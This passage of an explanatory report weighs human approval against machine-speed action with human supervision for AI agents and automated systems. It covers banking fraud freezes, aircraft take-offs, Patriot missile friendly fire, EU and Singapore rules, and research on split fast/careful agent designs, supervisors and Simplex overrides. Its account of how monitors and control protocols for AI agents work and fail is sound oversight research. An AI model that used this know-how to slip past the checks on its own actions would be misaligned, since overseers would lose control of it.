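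None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its recitals mention delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities' frameworks. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

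Authorities will also have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses methods that range from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that someone has been trained to use it. To find out how many errors overseers catch, an authority would have to run something like an experiment, for example by mixing known errors in with real cases.

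### Singapore's safeguards for agents in finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has dealt with AI agents more directly. On 3 July 2026, it published a paper with financial institutions and technology companies on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the proposed framework covers what an agent has authority to do, how a firm assesses each proposed action before the agent carries it out, when to bring in human oversight, and what records the firm keeps.

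SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisors' expectations, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS did not commit to making it mandatory. MAS had separately proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines cover AI agents and would apply to all financial institutions in proportion to their size and risk. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists human oversight among the draft's controls.

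Under SAFR, as under prior approval, a check should come before the action. But SAFR is based on the premise that agents increasingly work "at a speed beyond practical human intervention", as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* puts it, so software would presumably do most of the checking. The bank's system could test every proposed block against limits that people had set, and an analyst would see only the blocks that met some condition for human oversight.

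## The case for acting at machine speed under human supervision

If a bank forbids its AI agents to freeze an account without a person's consent, even while a thief is emptying it, the bank has in effect decided to let the thief take the money. People who favour supervision with intervention argue from such cases that when harm arrives faster than a person can respond, requiring consent means doing nothing, which may be the worst option. They would rather let the system act at once, within limits that people have set.

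A commentary on Mondaq applies this view to AI agents. It argues that the most complex and consequential agents work too fast, use too much data and deal with too many other agents for anyone to follow them closely enough to approve their actions, so it recommends that other machines check them, with people supervising from above. The commentary offers opinion rather than evidence, and in its view the monitoring tools are at least a year from being adequate.

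### How long a person has to intervene

A person can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect < time to harm

with every time counted from the start of the threat. Time to notice includes any wait in a queue, and time to take effect runs from the person's decision until the countermeasure works.

Suppose a thief begins a series of transfers that will empty an account in 40 seconds. The bank's monitor raises an alert after 5 seconds, and a free analyst sees it 10 seconds later. The analyst takes a minute to read the case and decide, and the freeze takes another 2 seconds to work. The account is therefore frozen after 77 seconds, when the money is already gone. Freezing it immediately on seeing the alert would stop the transfers after 17 seconds, but the analyst would not have checked the case.

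Now suppose the thief schedules a single transfer for the next morning, nine hours away. The alert waits in a queue for two hours, the analyst spends 20 minutes reading the history and phoning the customer, and cancelling the transfer takes a minute. That takes 2 hours and 21 minutes in total, leaving more than six hours to spare. Here the bank loses nothing by requiring consent, and an automatic freeze would only add the risk of a false alarm.

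Real time limits vary just as widely. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) notes that an airliner's collision-avoidance system gives pilots instructions for a manoeuvre 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and that they are supposed to respond within 5 seconds. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds ahead. People can also take longer to notice a hazard when they rely on alerts. *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, 2005) found that 20 students in a driving simulator took an average of 1.29 seconds to brake after several correct alerts, and 2.63 seconds when the next alert failed to come.

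The condition limits supervisors too. An analyst who is too slow to approve a freeze is also too slow to veto it. But a mistaken freeze does little harm in its first ten minutes, so the analyst may still have time to correct it. Supervision at machine speed is therefore most attractive when the threat is fast and the system's own mistakes cause damage slowly. If both are fast, the supervisor can stop only the next action, and human control over the current one depends on limits set in advance. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of it. A supervisor who can never act in time creates that illusion, as does a hurried approver.

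### Aborted take-offs

Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, worked out when authority should pass to a machine if an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The standard rule uses a speed called V1, which pilots know before take-off. They should stop if the aircraft hasn't reached V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing.

According to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), pilots have only one or two seconds to apply this simple rule. In that time they must recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and begin to close the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure.

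Inagaki built a probability model that included these uncertainties, assigned penalties to wrong and late decisions, and calculated the expected loss after an alert. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Just below V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate when unsure whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation. This holds even if the pilot's judgement is no worse near V1, because a correct decision to stop can come too late to be safe.

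Designers who want pilots to keep authority throughout could try to help them decide faster. The usual "Engine Failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (1999) compared this message with a display that showed "Go" or "Abort", and found the direct instruction more effective. But "Abort" may be right when it appears and wrong a moment later, a weakness that Inagaki, Takae and Moray call time-fragility. They argue that this may affect pilots' trust in the automation and their self-confidence.

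Better displays helped, but in experiments that Inagaki describes, decisions were more accurate when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer than when only the display had improved. His chapter gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how much accuracy an airline would lose by leaving the pilot in charge.

Pilots might also object to a computer that can take over. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) considers such automation necessary for safety but says it is not obvious that people will accept it. Inagaki suggests that operators could approve automatic life-saving actions beforehand. A pilot who did this would be agreeing to a general rule, not to each action the computer takes under it.

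Inagaki also describes a simulation that compared approval with supervision after a tube burst in a nuclear power plant, with automation at levels five, six and seven of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The emergency procedure finished fastest on average at level six, where the operator has a limited time to veto. Mental workload results were best at level seven, where the computer acts and then informs the operator. Level five, which requires approval before action, was best on neither measure, but these measures don't show whether the actions were right.

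### Too slow, or no better?

"A human would be too slow" and "a human would decide no better" are separate claims, though arguments for machine speed often merge them. The catch rate d, the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops, can be split accordingly:

d = s × j

Here s is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer gets to in time, and j is the share of those that the reviewer recognises as wrong. An analyst who gets to one error in ten in time and recognises 90% of those has a d of 9%. So does an analyst who gets to every error in time but recognises only 9%.

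The bank could help the first analyst by placing a short hold on doubtful payments. More time on the same evidence may not help the second much, so the bank should look at what that analyst sees and how it trains people. A poor analyst doesn't prove that the software is good, and the bank would still have to compare the analyst's errors with the software's.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, separate the two problems in driving. One driver fails to brake when the car in front slows sharply. Another starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. For the first driver, they compare a warning with automatic braking. Both require the computer to recognise the danger and to notice that the driver hasn't reacted, but the warning also requires the driver to respond:

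P(warning prevents accident) = P(braking prevents accident) × P(driver responds in time)

If automatic braking would prevent 94% of these accidents and 80% of drivers would respond to a warning in time (both figures are invented), a warning would prevent about 75%. With the same detector, a warning can never prevent more accidents than braking. But both designs have equally frequent false alarms, which are more dangerous when the car brakes because another car may hit it from behind. The case for automatic braking therefore depends on how often the detector is wrong, even if drivers are slow to respond.

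When a driver misjudges a lane change, one option between warning the driver and blocking the move is to stiffen the steering wheel. The driver can overrule this by pushing harder. The machine can then resist at once while the driver keeps the final decision, which is useful if either of them might be wrong.

### Missiles and network intrusions

Missile defence is the standard military case for machine speed. The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, has a manual mode, a mode that automates everything except pressing the fire button, and a fully automated mode. The fully automated mode exists because, as Inagaki explains, an attack may leave the operator too little time to complete the necessary actions, and waiting for the operator could then result in the loss of the ship.

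American policy allows for action at machine speed under human supervision. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require them to approve each shot. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every case. The Congressional Research Service (2026) was still describing the policy in these terms in March 2026.

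Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department for carrying the phrase over from the 2012 version without clarifying it. The criticism seems fair, since nobody could tell from the phrase alone whether a particular design complies. But a rule requiring human approval of every shot would rule out fully automated missile defence. The directive also requires rigorous testing and established training and doctrine, so much of the human control it calls for comes before any fighting.

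The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, but defenders there also cite the need for speed. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to another system on the network, a period it calls "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that in one intrusion the attackers began taking data out within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells defences against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound urgent.

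Suppose a bank's security analyst sees an alert after 10 minutes, investigates for another 10 and takes one more to disconnect the affected laptop. At 21 minutes, the analyst is faster than the average intruder but slower than one who needs four minutes or 27 seconds. Comparing the analyst with the average may also overstate how often the analyst would be fast enough, because a few intrusions that take hours would raise the average even if many were quick.

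Laptops are suited to automatic disconnection because the bank can reconnect one within minutes if the alert was false. If the software disconnected the server that handles every payment, a false alarm would stop the bank's business, and an attacker might try to cause one. CrowdStrike's figures show that people can be too slow, but they don't measure whether software or an analyst is better at telling an intruder from an employee working late.

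### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Critics of machine speed can point to the US Army's use of Patriot in the Iraq war. Patriot is a highly automated ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. It has semi-automatic and automatic modes, and CNAS (2017), an American defence think tank, describes it as one of the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat. During the invasion, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile attacking its radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

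The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found several causes but cautioned that the data were often too limited to determine them exactly. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals with them performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries also got little information from other radars and sometimes had little contact with their own headquarters. Finally, the operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

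The Board's public summary doesn't say how long the crews had to decide. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight times of two types of Iraqi missile at three to four minutes and six to seven minutes. A crew would have had only part of that time, since the radar first had to detect and classify the missile.

Patriot fired on nine enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Its two mistaken shoot-downs of coalition aircraft amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of its 11 engagements, in line with the 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports and calls unacceptable. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even very rare mistakes can make up a large share of engagements.

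Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused any damage or deaths. The Board called this a substantial success and said that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design. According to the MIT slides, a missed missile could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If these errors killed 1,000 and 10 people respectively, firing would minimise expected deaths whenever the chance that the target was a missile exceeded about 1%.

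The reply shows that automation can be worthwhile, but not that it was set up well for this war. Iraq didn't launch the heavy attacks that would have justified such an automatic protocol, and the Board concluded that Patriot needed "more operator involvement and control".

More time for the crews might not have saved the aircraft, however. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. The crews also had a faulty identification signal and little information from other radars. The Board therefore wanted new software, displays and training along with more operator control. It also expected crews in future wars to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, with less time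 to tell them apart.

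## The case for a quick and a careful pathway

A bank that treats every payment alike has to pick a single balance between speed and accuracy, and a single balance between autonomy and control. A review that suits a suspicious transfer then also delays the monthly electricity bill. Supporters of split designs say the bank can avoid this by giving most decisions to a quick pathway and keeping a careful pathway for the few that need it.

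In the earlier example of the good reviewer, with the cost of wrongful refusals included, a bank that reviews every payment loses about $143 per payment compared with reviewing none. If it splits the payments and reviews only the tenth that carry a 9.1% risk, it gains about $721 per payment compared with reviewing none, and still prevents 91% of the harm that a full review would prevent.

An article published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues that if AI agents need approval for every step, the delays add up over a long task, the approving system becomes a single point of failure, and staff quietly bypass it. It proposes letting agents take routine, reversible steps within limits that people have authorised in advance and can withdraw. Only irreversible actions, or those that cross a boundary such as access to sensitive data, would have to wait for approval. The article offers no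 measurements, and reversible steps can still be dangerous in combination, like the raised transfer limit and the new payee in the earlier example. It also calls for continuous monitoring of whole sequences, which might catch such combinations.

### From psychology to software

The terms "fast" and "slow" come from psychology. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised the distinction between System 1, which is quick and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and analytical. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) turned this distinction into a software architecture called SOFAI, for "Slow and Fast AI". Its fast solvers rely on past experience, its slow solvers reason about the problem, and a "metacognitive" agent decides when to use the slow ones.

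*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022) describes how that agent decides. A fast solver always answers first. The metacognitive agent then considers the answer, the solver's confidence in it, the resources available, how much slow reasoning would use, and the reward for getting the problem right. The agent doesn't assume the slow solver is better, and fast solvers can take over tasks as they gain experience. Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Slow Planning*, report that a SOFAI planner solved a wider set of problems than leading planners, with a trade-off between time and accuracy that they consider acceptable. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) uses an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. It criticises earlier versions for choosing between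 the two instead of letting them work together.

Google DeepMind's Talker-Reasoner design divides the work between a quick part and a careful one. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes a sleep coach in which a Talker writes the replies to the user while a Reasoner plans, uses tools and takes actions. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists similar designs, some of which have an even simpler quick part, such as a small language model or a fixed set of rules.

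The engineering reason for combining the two is that purely fast models may skip important steps, while slow ones often take too long or overthink (*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025). That would be true whether or not people think in two systems, and Wen and colleagues say they have no evidence that their own design works the way human thinking does.

### A filter that passes on the hard cases

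The bank's existing chain, which runs from a scoring agent to an investigating agent to an analyst, is a serial design. Each can settle a payment by releasing or blocking it. Some AI coding tools use a two-stage serial check before an agent may run a command.

Only the escalated cases face extra delay. Suppose scoring takes 0.1 seconds, 3% of payments go on to the investigating agent for another 1.5 seconds, and 0.2% of all payments go on to an analyst, who takes two hours including the queue. Then 97% of payments wait 0.1 seconds, but the average wait is about 14.5 seconds, nearly all of it due to the analyst's cases. The average is therefore a poor measure of what the bank's customers experience, since hardly anyone waits 14.5 seconds.

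The weak point of a serial design is its filter. If the scoring agent confidently approves 20 of every 100 frauds, the later stages never receive them, and the bank can't catch more than 80 however good its analysts are. The bank could pass on more cases, but that would lengthen the analysts' queue. The careful stage also has to be better than the filter on the cases it receives, and the investigating agent in Sharma's experiment was not.

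### Acting while another agent thinks

In a serial design, an escalated decision has to wait, which is too slow for an agent in the middle of a road. Wen and colleagues therefore built AgileThinker, in which two language models run at the same time. A planning model starts from a snapshot of the situation and reasons at length while the situation keeps changing. Near the end of each time step, a reactive model receives the current situation and whatever the planner has written so far, then chooses one action. It is instructed to treat the planner's reasoning as guidance, because it may be out of date.

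Only the reactive model acts, and the planner can't block it or make it wait. When the planner is slow, its advice is out of date by the time it arrives.

Wen and colleagues tested the design on three simple video games. In *Freeway*, the player crosses several lanes of traffic. In *Snake*, a growing snake has to eat apples before they disappear, without hitting a wall or itself. In *Overcooked*, the player cooks soup with a partner who follows a separate script. The games keep running while the agent reasons. If it doesn't produce an action in time, the game applies a default, which is to keep going in *Snake* and to stand still in *Overcooked*.

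They measured time in tokens, because the time a model takes to write is almost proportional to the number of tokens it produces. The reactive model was DeepSeek's V3, which answers directly, and the planner was the same company's R1, which reasons first. These are the average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best score any agent achieved:

| Tokens before the game moves on | Reactive model alone | Planner alone | AgileThinker |
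|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planner does best with plenty of time and is nearly useless without it. The reactive model is unaffected by time pressure but does poorly on hard problems. With the limit fixed at 8,000 tokens, its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

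AgileThinker's advantage doesn't come mainly from the extra computing power of running two models. When the two models took turns within the same total number of tokens, its average score at 8,000 tokens fell only from 0.77 to 0.72. Wen and colleagues also found that cutting a careful pathway short didn't produce a good quick one. R1 averaged 0.01 when they stopped it at its token limit and required an answer, though a model trained to work under time limits might do better.

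The claim that AgileThinker "consistently" outperforms agents with only one kind of reasoning goes a little too far. In *Snake*, the planner on its own won at 32,000 tokens, and the reactive model on its own won at 4,000. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, the reactive model on its own won two out of three hard games at 4,000 tokens. When there is very little time, the time spent reading the planner's notes may outweigh their benefit.

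The time steps were also long. At the speed of DeepSeek's own service, 4,000 tokens take about three minutes, and a further test in real time gave the agents six minutes per step. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but the results provide little evidence about decisions that must be made in a second or two.

### A supervisor that usually stays silent

AgileThinker's planner runs continuously. A bank might prefer a slow agent that monitors the others and reasons only when something seems to be going wrong. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a supervisor for agents that answer questions by searching for information. These agents tend to lose track of their goal. In one example, an agent found the actress it needed with its first search, then searched for the same film three more times.

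After each step, the supervisor reads the agent's history and judges, in a single token, whether stepping in now would strongly affect the outcome. This takes about 0.3 seconds. If not, the agent carries on. If so, the supervisor reasons for about 30 seconds and writes a short note that the agent sees before its next action.

The quick judgement gives a priority v between 0 and 1, and the designers set a threshold τ. The odds that the slow reasoning runs are

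odds of intervening = [v / (1 − v)] / [τ / (1 − τ)]

With v at 0.8, for example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the chance of an intervention from 80% to about 31%. Operators can therefore change how often the supervisor steps in without retraining it.

With the threshold set to allow about one intervention per task, supervision raised the average score on seven sets of questions from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100. (The score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.) The agent would have waited about 30 seconds per task, compared with about three minutes if slow reasoning had followed each of the roughly six steps. But when the supervisor intervened as often as it could, the gain rose from 6.7 points to 17.1. The split made each intervention more valuable by placing it where it mattered most, but there was still a trade-off between latency and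 accuracy.

The supervisor was also a stronger model than the agent it supervised, which may explain part of the gain. The stronger model can't explain all of the gain, because the same model, trained the same way, added only about 3 points when it wrote a plan beforehand and about 2 when it checked the answer at the end.

Shen and colleagues then put the supervisor in charge of a team of five agents: a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser. Whenever one agent passed its work to another, the supervisor could let it through, attach a note or send it back. In this version, the supervisor had limited power to block work, and the whole team might have to wait for its decision. Before training, a supervisor that intervened at every handoff lowered the score by 7.1 points and raised the number of steps from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, it raised the score by 5.3 points, and the number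 of steps was 11.9.

The method needs slow reasoning as well as quick judgement. Shen and colleagues trained the quick judgement to find moments when an intervention would change the outcome a lot, for better or worse. It therefore ranks a moment when most notes would spoil a good answer as high as one when most would fix a bad answer, and the slow reasoning has to tell the two apart. Their evidence also comes only from search questions, where a wrong answer harms nobody.

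### A simple controller that can overrule a capable one

Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha described in 2001, lets the simpler component override the more complex one. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but proven to work, while the other is fast but nobody has managed to prove that it works. The system starts a timer and runs the fast program first, letting it rearrange the items but not alter them. If the fast program finishes in time, the system quickly checks whether the list is in order. If the program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, and the wait is never longer than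 the timer, the check and the slow program combined.

Nobody can check a command to an aircraft's controls in this way, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Simplex instead makes an easier check, which is whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state from which the simple controller could keep it stable. If it would, Simplex allows the command, even a poor one. Otherwise, Simplex rejects it and the simple controller takes over. The capable controller acts most of the time, the monitor can block it at any moment, and an ordinary command waits only for a short calculation.

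Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software was new and sophisticated. Its secondary software is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary software can handle.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) apply the design to robots and vehicles that run on neural networks. They consider such networks not yet trustworthy because unusual inputs, changed conditions and deliberate attacks can make them misbehave. With Simplex, engineers don't have to prove that the network is safe, but they do have to show that its faults can't corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs in time, and that it works despite the faults they have planned for. They also need a good model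 of which states are safe, and damage to the vehicle could make that model wrong.

A bank has no such model because it can't calculate how long a family can manage without its account. It could imitate the design by letting the investigating agent take only actions that an analyst can undo within an hour, and using a fixed program to reject all others. But this only limits how long the harm lasts, and an hour may be too long for someone trying to pay at a hospital.

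In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in physical and networked systems, Du and Chan (2026) argue that guarantees weaken as the model moves closer to the fast control loop. Guarantees are strongest when a model writes code for an industrial controller, because engineers can verify the code before they use it. They are weaker when the model sets targets and limits for a proven controller, and weakest when it issues the commands. Du and Chan's example of the last case is RT-2, a model that directly controls a robot and has essentially no formal guarantees.

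Du and Chan recommend the middle position for current systems. The language model revises the targets every few seconds or minutes, a filter checks them, and a conventional controller keeps the machine stable from one millisecond to the next. The error in the controller's commands is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the model's settings, so small errors do limited damage. But this argument depends on large errors being rare and on engineers knowing how rare. Du and Chan call it "a design template, not a theorem" and regard the lack of formal proofs of stability as the field's central open problem.

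### High automation with high human control

Split designs fit the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's 2020 argument that a good design can have a lot of both automation and human control. He put the two on separate axes, whereas on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, more automation means less human control. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and when.

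The objection is that the person and the machine control different things. In automatic mode, the photographer has full control over the framing but very little over the exposure. If an analyst and an AI agent disagree about whether to freeze an account in the next 40 seconds, only one of them can have the final say. The two axes may therefore describe the bank's system as a whole but not any single decision in it.

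Shneiderman's defenders could reply that people mostly care about outcomes, and that limits set in advance give them control over outcomes. Sha mentions a hospital pump that gives patients another dose of painkiller when they press a button. The system has to stay safe even if they press it too often. Both the patient and the staff have real control, but the patient's control stops at the limit, so someone in severe pain may not find the reply convincing.

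The objection seems right about single decisions that can't be delayed. Shneiderman's point still holds for systems that make many decisions. A bank, for example, can automate nearly all of its payments and still give its analysts real power over the most important ones, but success depends on those payments reaching the analysts in time.

### Escalation rules and safe defaults

Every split design needs a sound rule for when to involve the careful pathway. The bank could escalate cases where its scoring agent has low confidence. This works only if confidence is low where errors are likely, and the agent may confidently rate a transfer as safe when a thief has copied the customer's habits. The bank could also escalate by potential harm, for example by sending every freeze and every transfer above $50,000 to an analyst whatever the score. This catches some confident mistakes, but it also sends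 analysts many harmless cases and misses small thefts that add up. Combining the two rules is probably best, since whether a review is worthwhile depends on both the chance of an error and the harm it would do.

The other designs have versions of the same problem. AgileThinker has no escalation, but its reactive model has to judge at every step how much of an old plan still applies. Much of Simplex's appeal is that it doesn't rely on the capable controller's confidence, but it needs an accurate model of what is safe.

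A split design also needs a safe default to use until the careful pathway answers. In *Snake*, the default is to go straight on, which is harmless in open space but fatal if there is a wall ahead. In Du and Chan's model of a supervised controller, the controller keeps its last setting when a call to the language model fails, which is fine only as long as conditions haven't changed much.

The bank can choose its default by comparing the average cost per minute of leaving the account open with that of holding it. Suppose a thief would take $500 a minute from an open account, while a mistaken hold would cost an honest customer $10 a minute. If there is a 20% chance of a thief, leaving the account open costs $100 a minute on average and holding it costs $8, so the bank should hold it. If the chance is 1%, the costs are $5 and $9.90, so the bank should leave it open. The break-even point is about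 2%, far below the certainty most people would want before a permanent freeze.

A mistaken hold harms the customer more per minute the longer it lasts, so the bank also has to decide what happens if no analyst gets to the case. It could lift the hold automatically after a day unless an analyst renews it, but then a thief could wait for the hold to expire.

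## Does more time for reasoning produce better decisions?

A careful pathway is worth its delay only if it leads to better decisions than the quick one. An AI agent can take longer because it runs a larger model, writes out more reasoning before it answers, or consults other agents. Each has improved decisions in some experiments and made them worse in others.

### Scoring an action when it takes effect

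Suppose the bank's investigating agent sees $3,000 left in an account, thinks for 20 seconds and concludes that the bank should freeze it. That was the right answer when the agent started, but the thief has since taken the $3,000. Most tests of AI agents would still give full marks, because they stop the clock while the agent thinks. Kang and colleagues, whose scoring rule came up earlier, would give none. As a formula, the rule is

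reward = R(action, given the state of the world at time t + Δ)

where t is the moment the agent receives its information and Δ is the time it takes to respond.

They built two tests on this principle. The first, HFTBench, replays one day's second-by-second prices for shares in Nvidia and Amazon. An agent starts with $10,000 and decides whether to trade whenever the gap between the buying and selling prices exceeds 2%. A simulated exchange ranks the agents by response time and gives faster ones better prices. The second test is the video game *Street Fighter*, in which agents choose moves while the fight goes on.

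All the agents ran on Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models usually decide better but respond more slowly. Engineers can speed a model up by rounding the numbers it calculates with. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 does little harm, but rounding everything to 4 bits severely degraded these models' performance. Kang and colleagues' method, FPX, therefore rounds only some of a model's layers to 4 bits. It measures how much the rounding distorts each layer's output, then rounds the least affected layers, up to a share the designer chooses.

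These are the results for the best model in each test. The win rate is against the same model at 16 bits.

| Share of layers at 4 bits (rest at 8) | Trading, 14 billion parameters: response time | Daily yield | *Street Fighter*, 3 billion parameters: response time | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | not reported | not reported | 200 ms | 80.0% |
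| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |

In both tests a little rounding seemed to help, and more rounding soon wrecked the agent's decisions.

The best model size differed between trading and *Street Fighter*. In trading, the largest model did best. A model half its size responded in about half the time and lost money, and speeding that model up from 619 to 394 milliseconds increased its loss from 3.3% to 12.9%. Kang and colleagues explain that a trading agent has to recognise complex patterns in past prices, which small models often miss. *Street Fighter* has less strategic depth, so a quick model with 3 billion parameters did better than a slower one with 7 billion. Responding in less than about 200 milliseconds gains nothing, because each move in the game takes that long. The smallest model responded in 142 milliseconds and did badly because its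 choices were worse.

The yields are weak evidence about real trading. Kang and colleagues assumed that an agent's price worsens linearly as its response time grows, and a gentler slope would favour slower, more precise models. They also tested only two shares on a single day. For *Street Fighter*, the abstract describes FPX as "improving win rate by up to 80%", but 80% is the win rate itself. Ordinary 8-bit rounding reached 72.5%, a difference of three wins in the 40 matches that each pair of models played.

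### Training an agent to reason against the clock

FPX fixes an agent's speed in advance, but the bank's agent may need two seconds for one decision and two minutes for the next. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to choose how long to reason. They used two games, *Snake* and *Frogger*, where the player in *Frogger* guides a frog across lanes of traffic. As in Wen and colleagues' games, each step lasts a set number of tokens.

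The model trained on games that kept running while it reasoned. It received each new state of the game as it was reasoning, so it could change its planned move if a car was coming. The games started slowly, at 1,600 tokens per step, and sped up during training.

Schneider and colleagues compared this model with others that started from the same 4-billion-parameter model. One had trained in games that waited for it. Another had trained with a hard limit on its reasoning, which forced it to act before every step. These are the shares of games they won on a *Frogger* task that none of them had practised, which was to cross the road and come back:

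| Tokens per step | Trained in games that wait | Trained with a hard limit | Trained in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The model trained in games that wait for each move never lost through a bad move, only because cars hit the frog while it was still thinking. The model with the hard limit never moved too late, but at 200 tokens or fewer it lost more than 70% of its games through bad moves. The model trained in real time made both kinds of error, but far fewer in total. At 50 tokens, it moved too late in 19% of games and made bad moves in about 12%.

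Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker, which pairs a planner with a reactive model, and a model that acts without reasoning. On unpractised tasks in both games, averaged over all four speeds, the model trained in real time earned 83% of the possible reward and AgileThinker earned 18%. This is weak evidence against AgileThinker's design, because they built their version from the model that had trained in games that pause until the model acts. The comparison with the non-reasoning model is more informative. Even under the greatest time pressure, 50 tokens per step, the model trained in real time did at least as well as the non-reasoning model, so a little reasoning didn't hurt.

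Different parts of the training mattered at different speeds. On *Snake* tasks the model had practised, at 200 tokens per step, training in real time raised the score from 0.16 to 0.56, and letting the model see new states as it reasoned raised it further to 0.94. Gradually speeding up the games during training added nothing at that speed, but at 100 tokens per step it raised the score from 0.57 to 0.90.

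These results come from one small model in two simple games, with time measured in tokens. The method also requires an environment that the trainers can slow down. A bank can't slow down real thieves, so it would have to train its agent against simulated ones, and the agent would learn to be only as quick as the simulation required.

### Reasoning before the decision arises

Another approach is to do the slow reasoning before a decision is needed. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models spend hours writing, testing and revising a program for each of 27 standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated body walk. The finished programs then ran on an ordinary processor without a language model.

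Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the best of ten models, wrote programs that averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1 and took 96 seconds to run all the tests. PPO, a standard method that trains a small neural network by trial and error, scored 0.656 and took 147 seconds. SemIf-4B, a general decision model that chose every action itself without training on the tasks, scored 0.239 and took about 74 hours.

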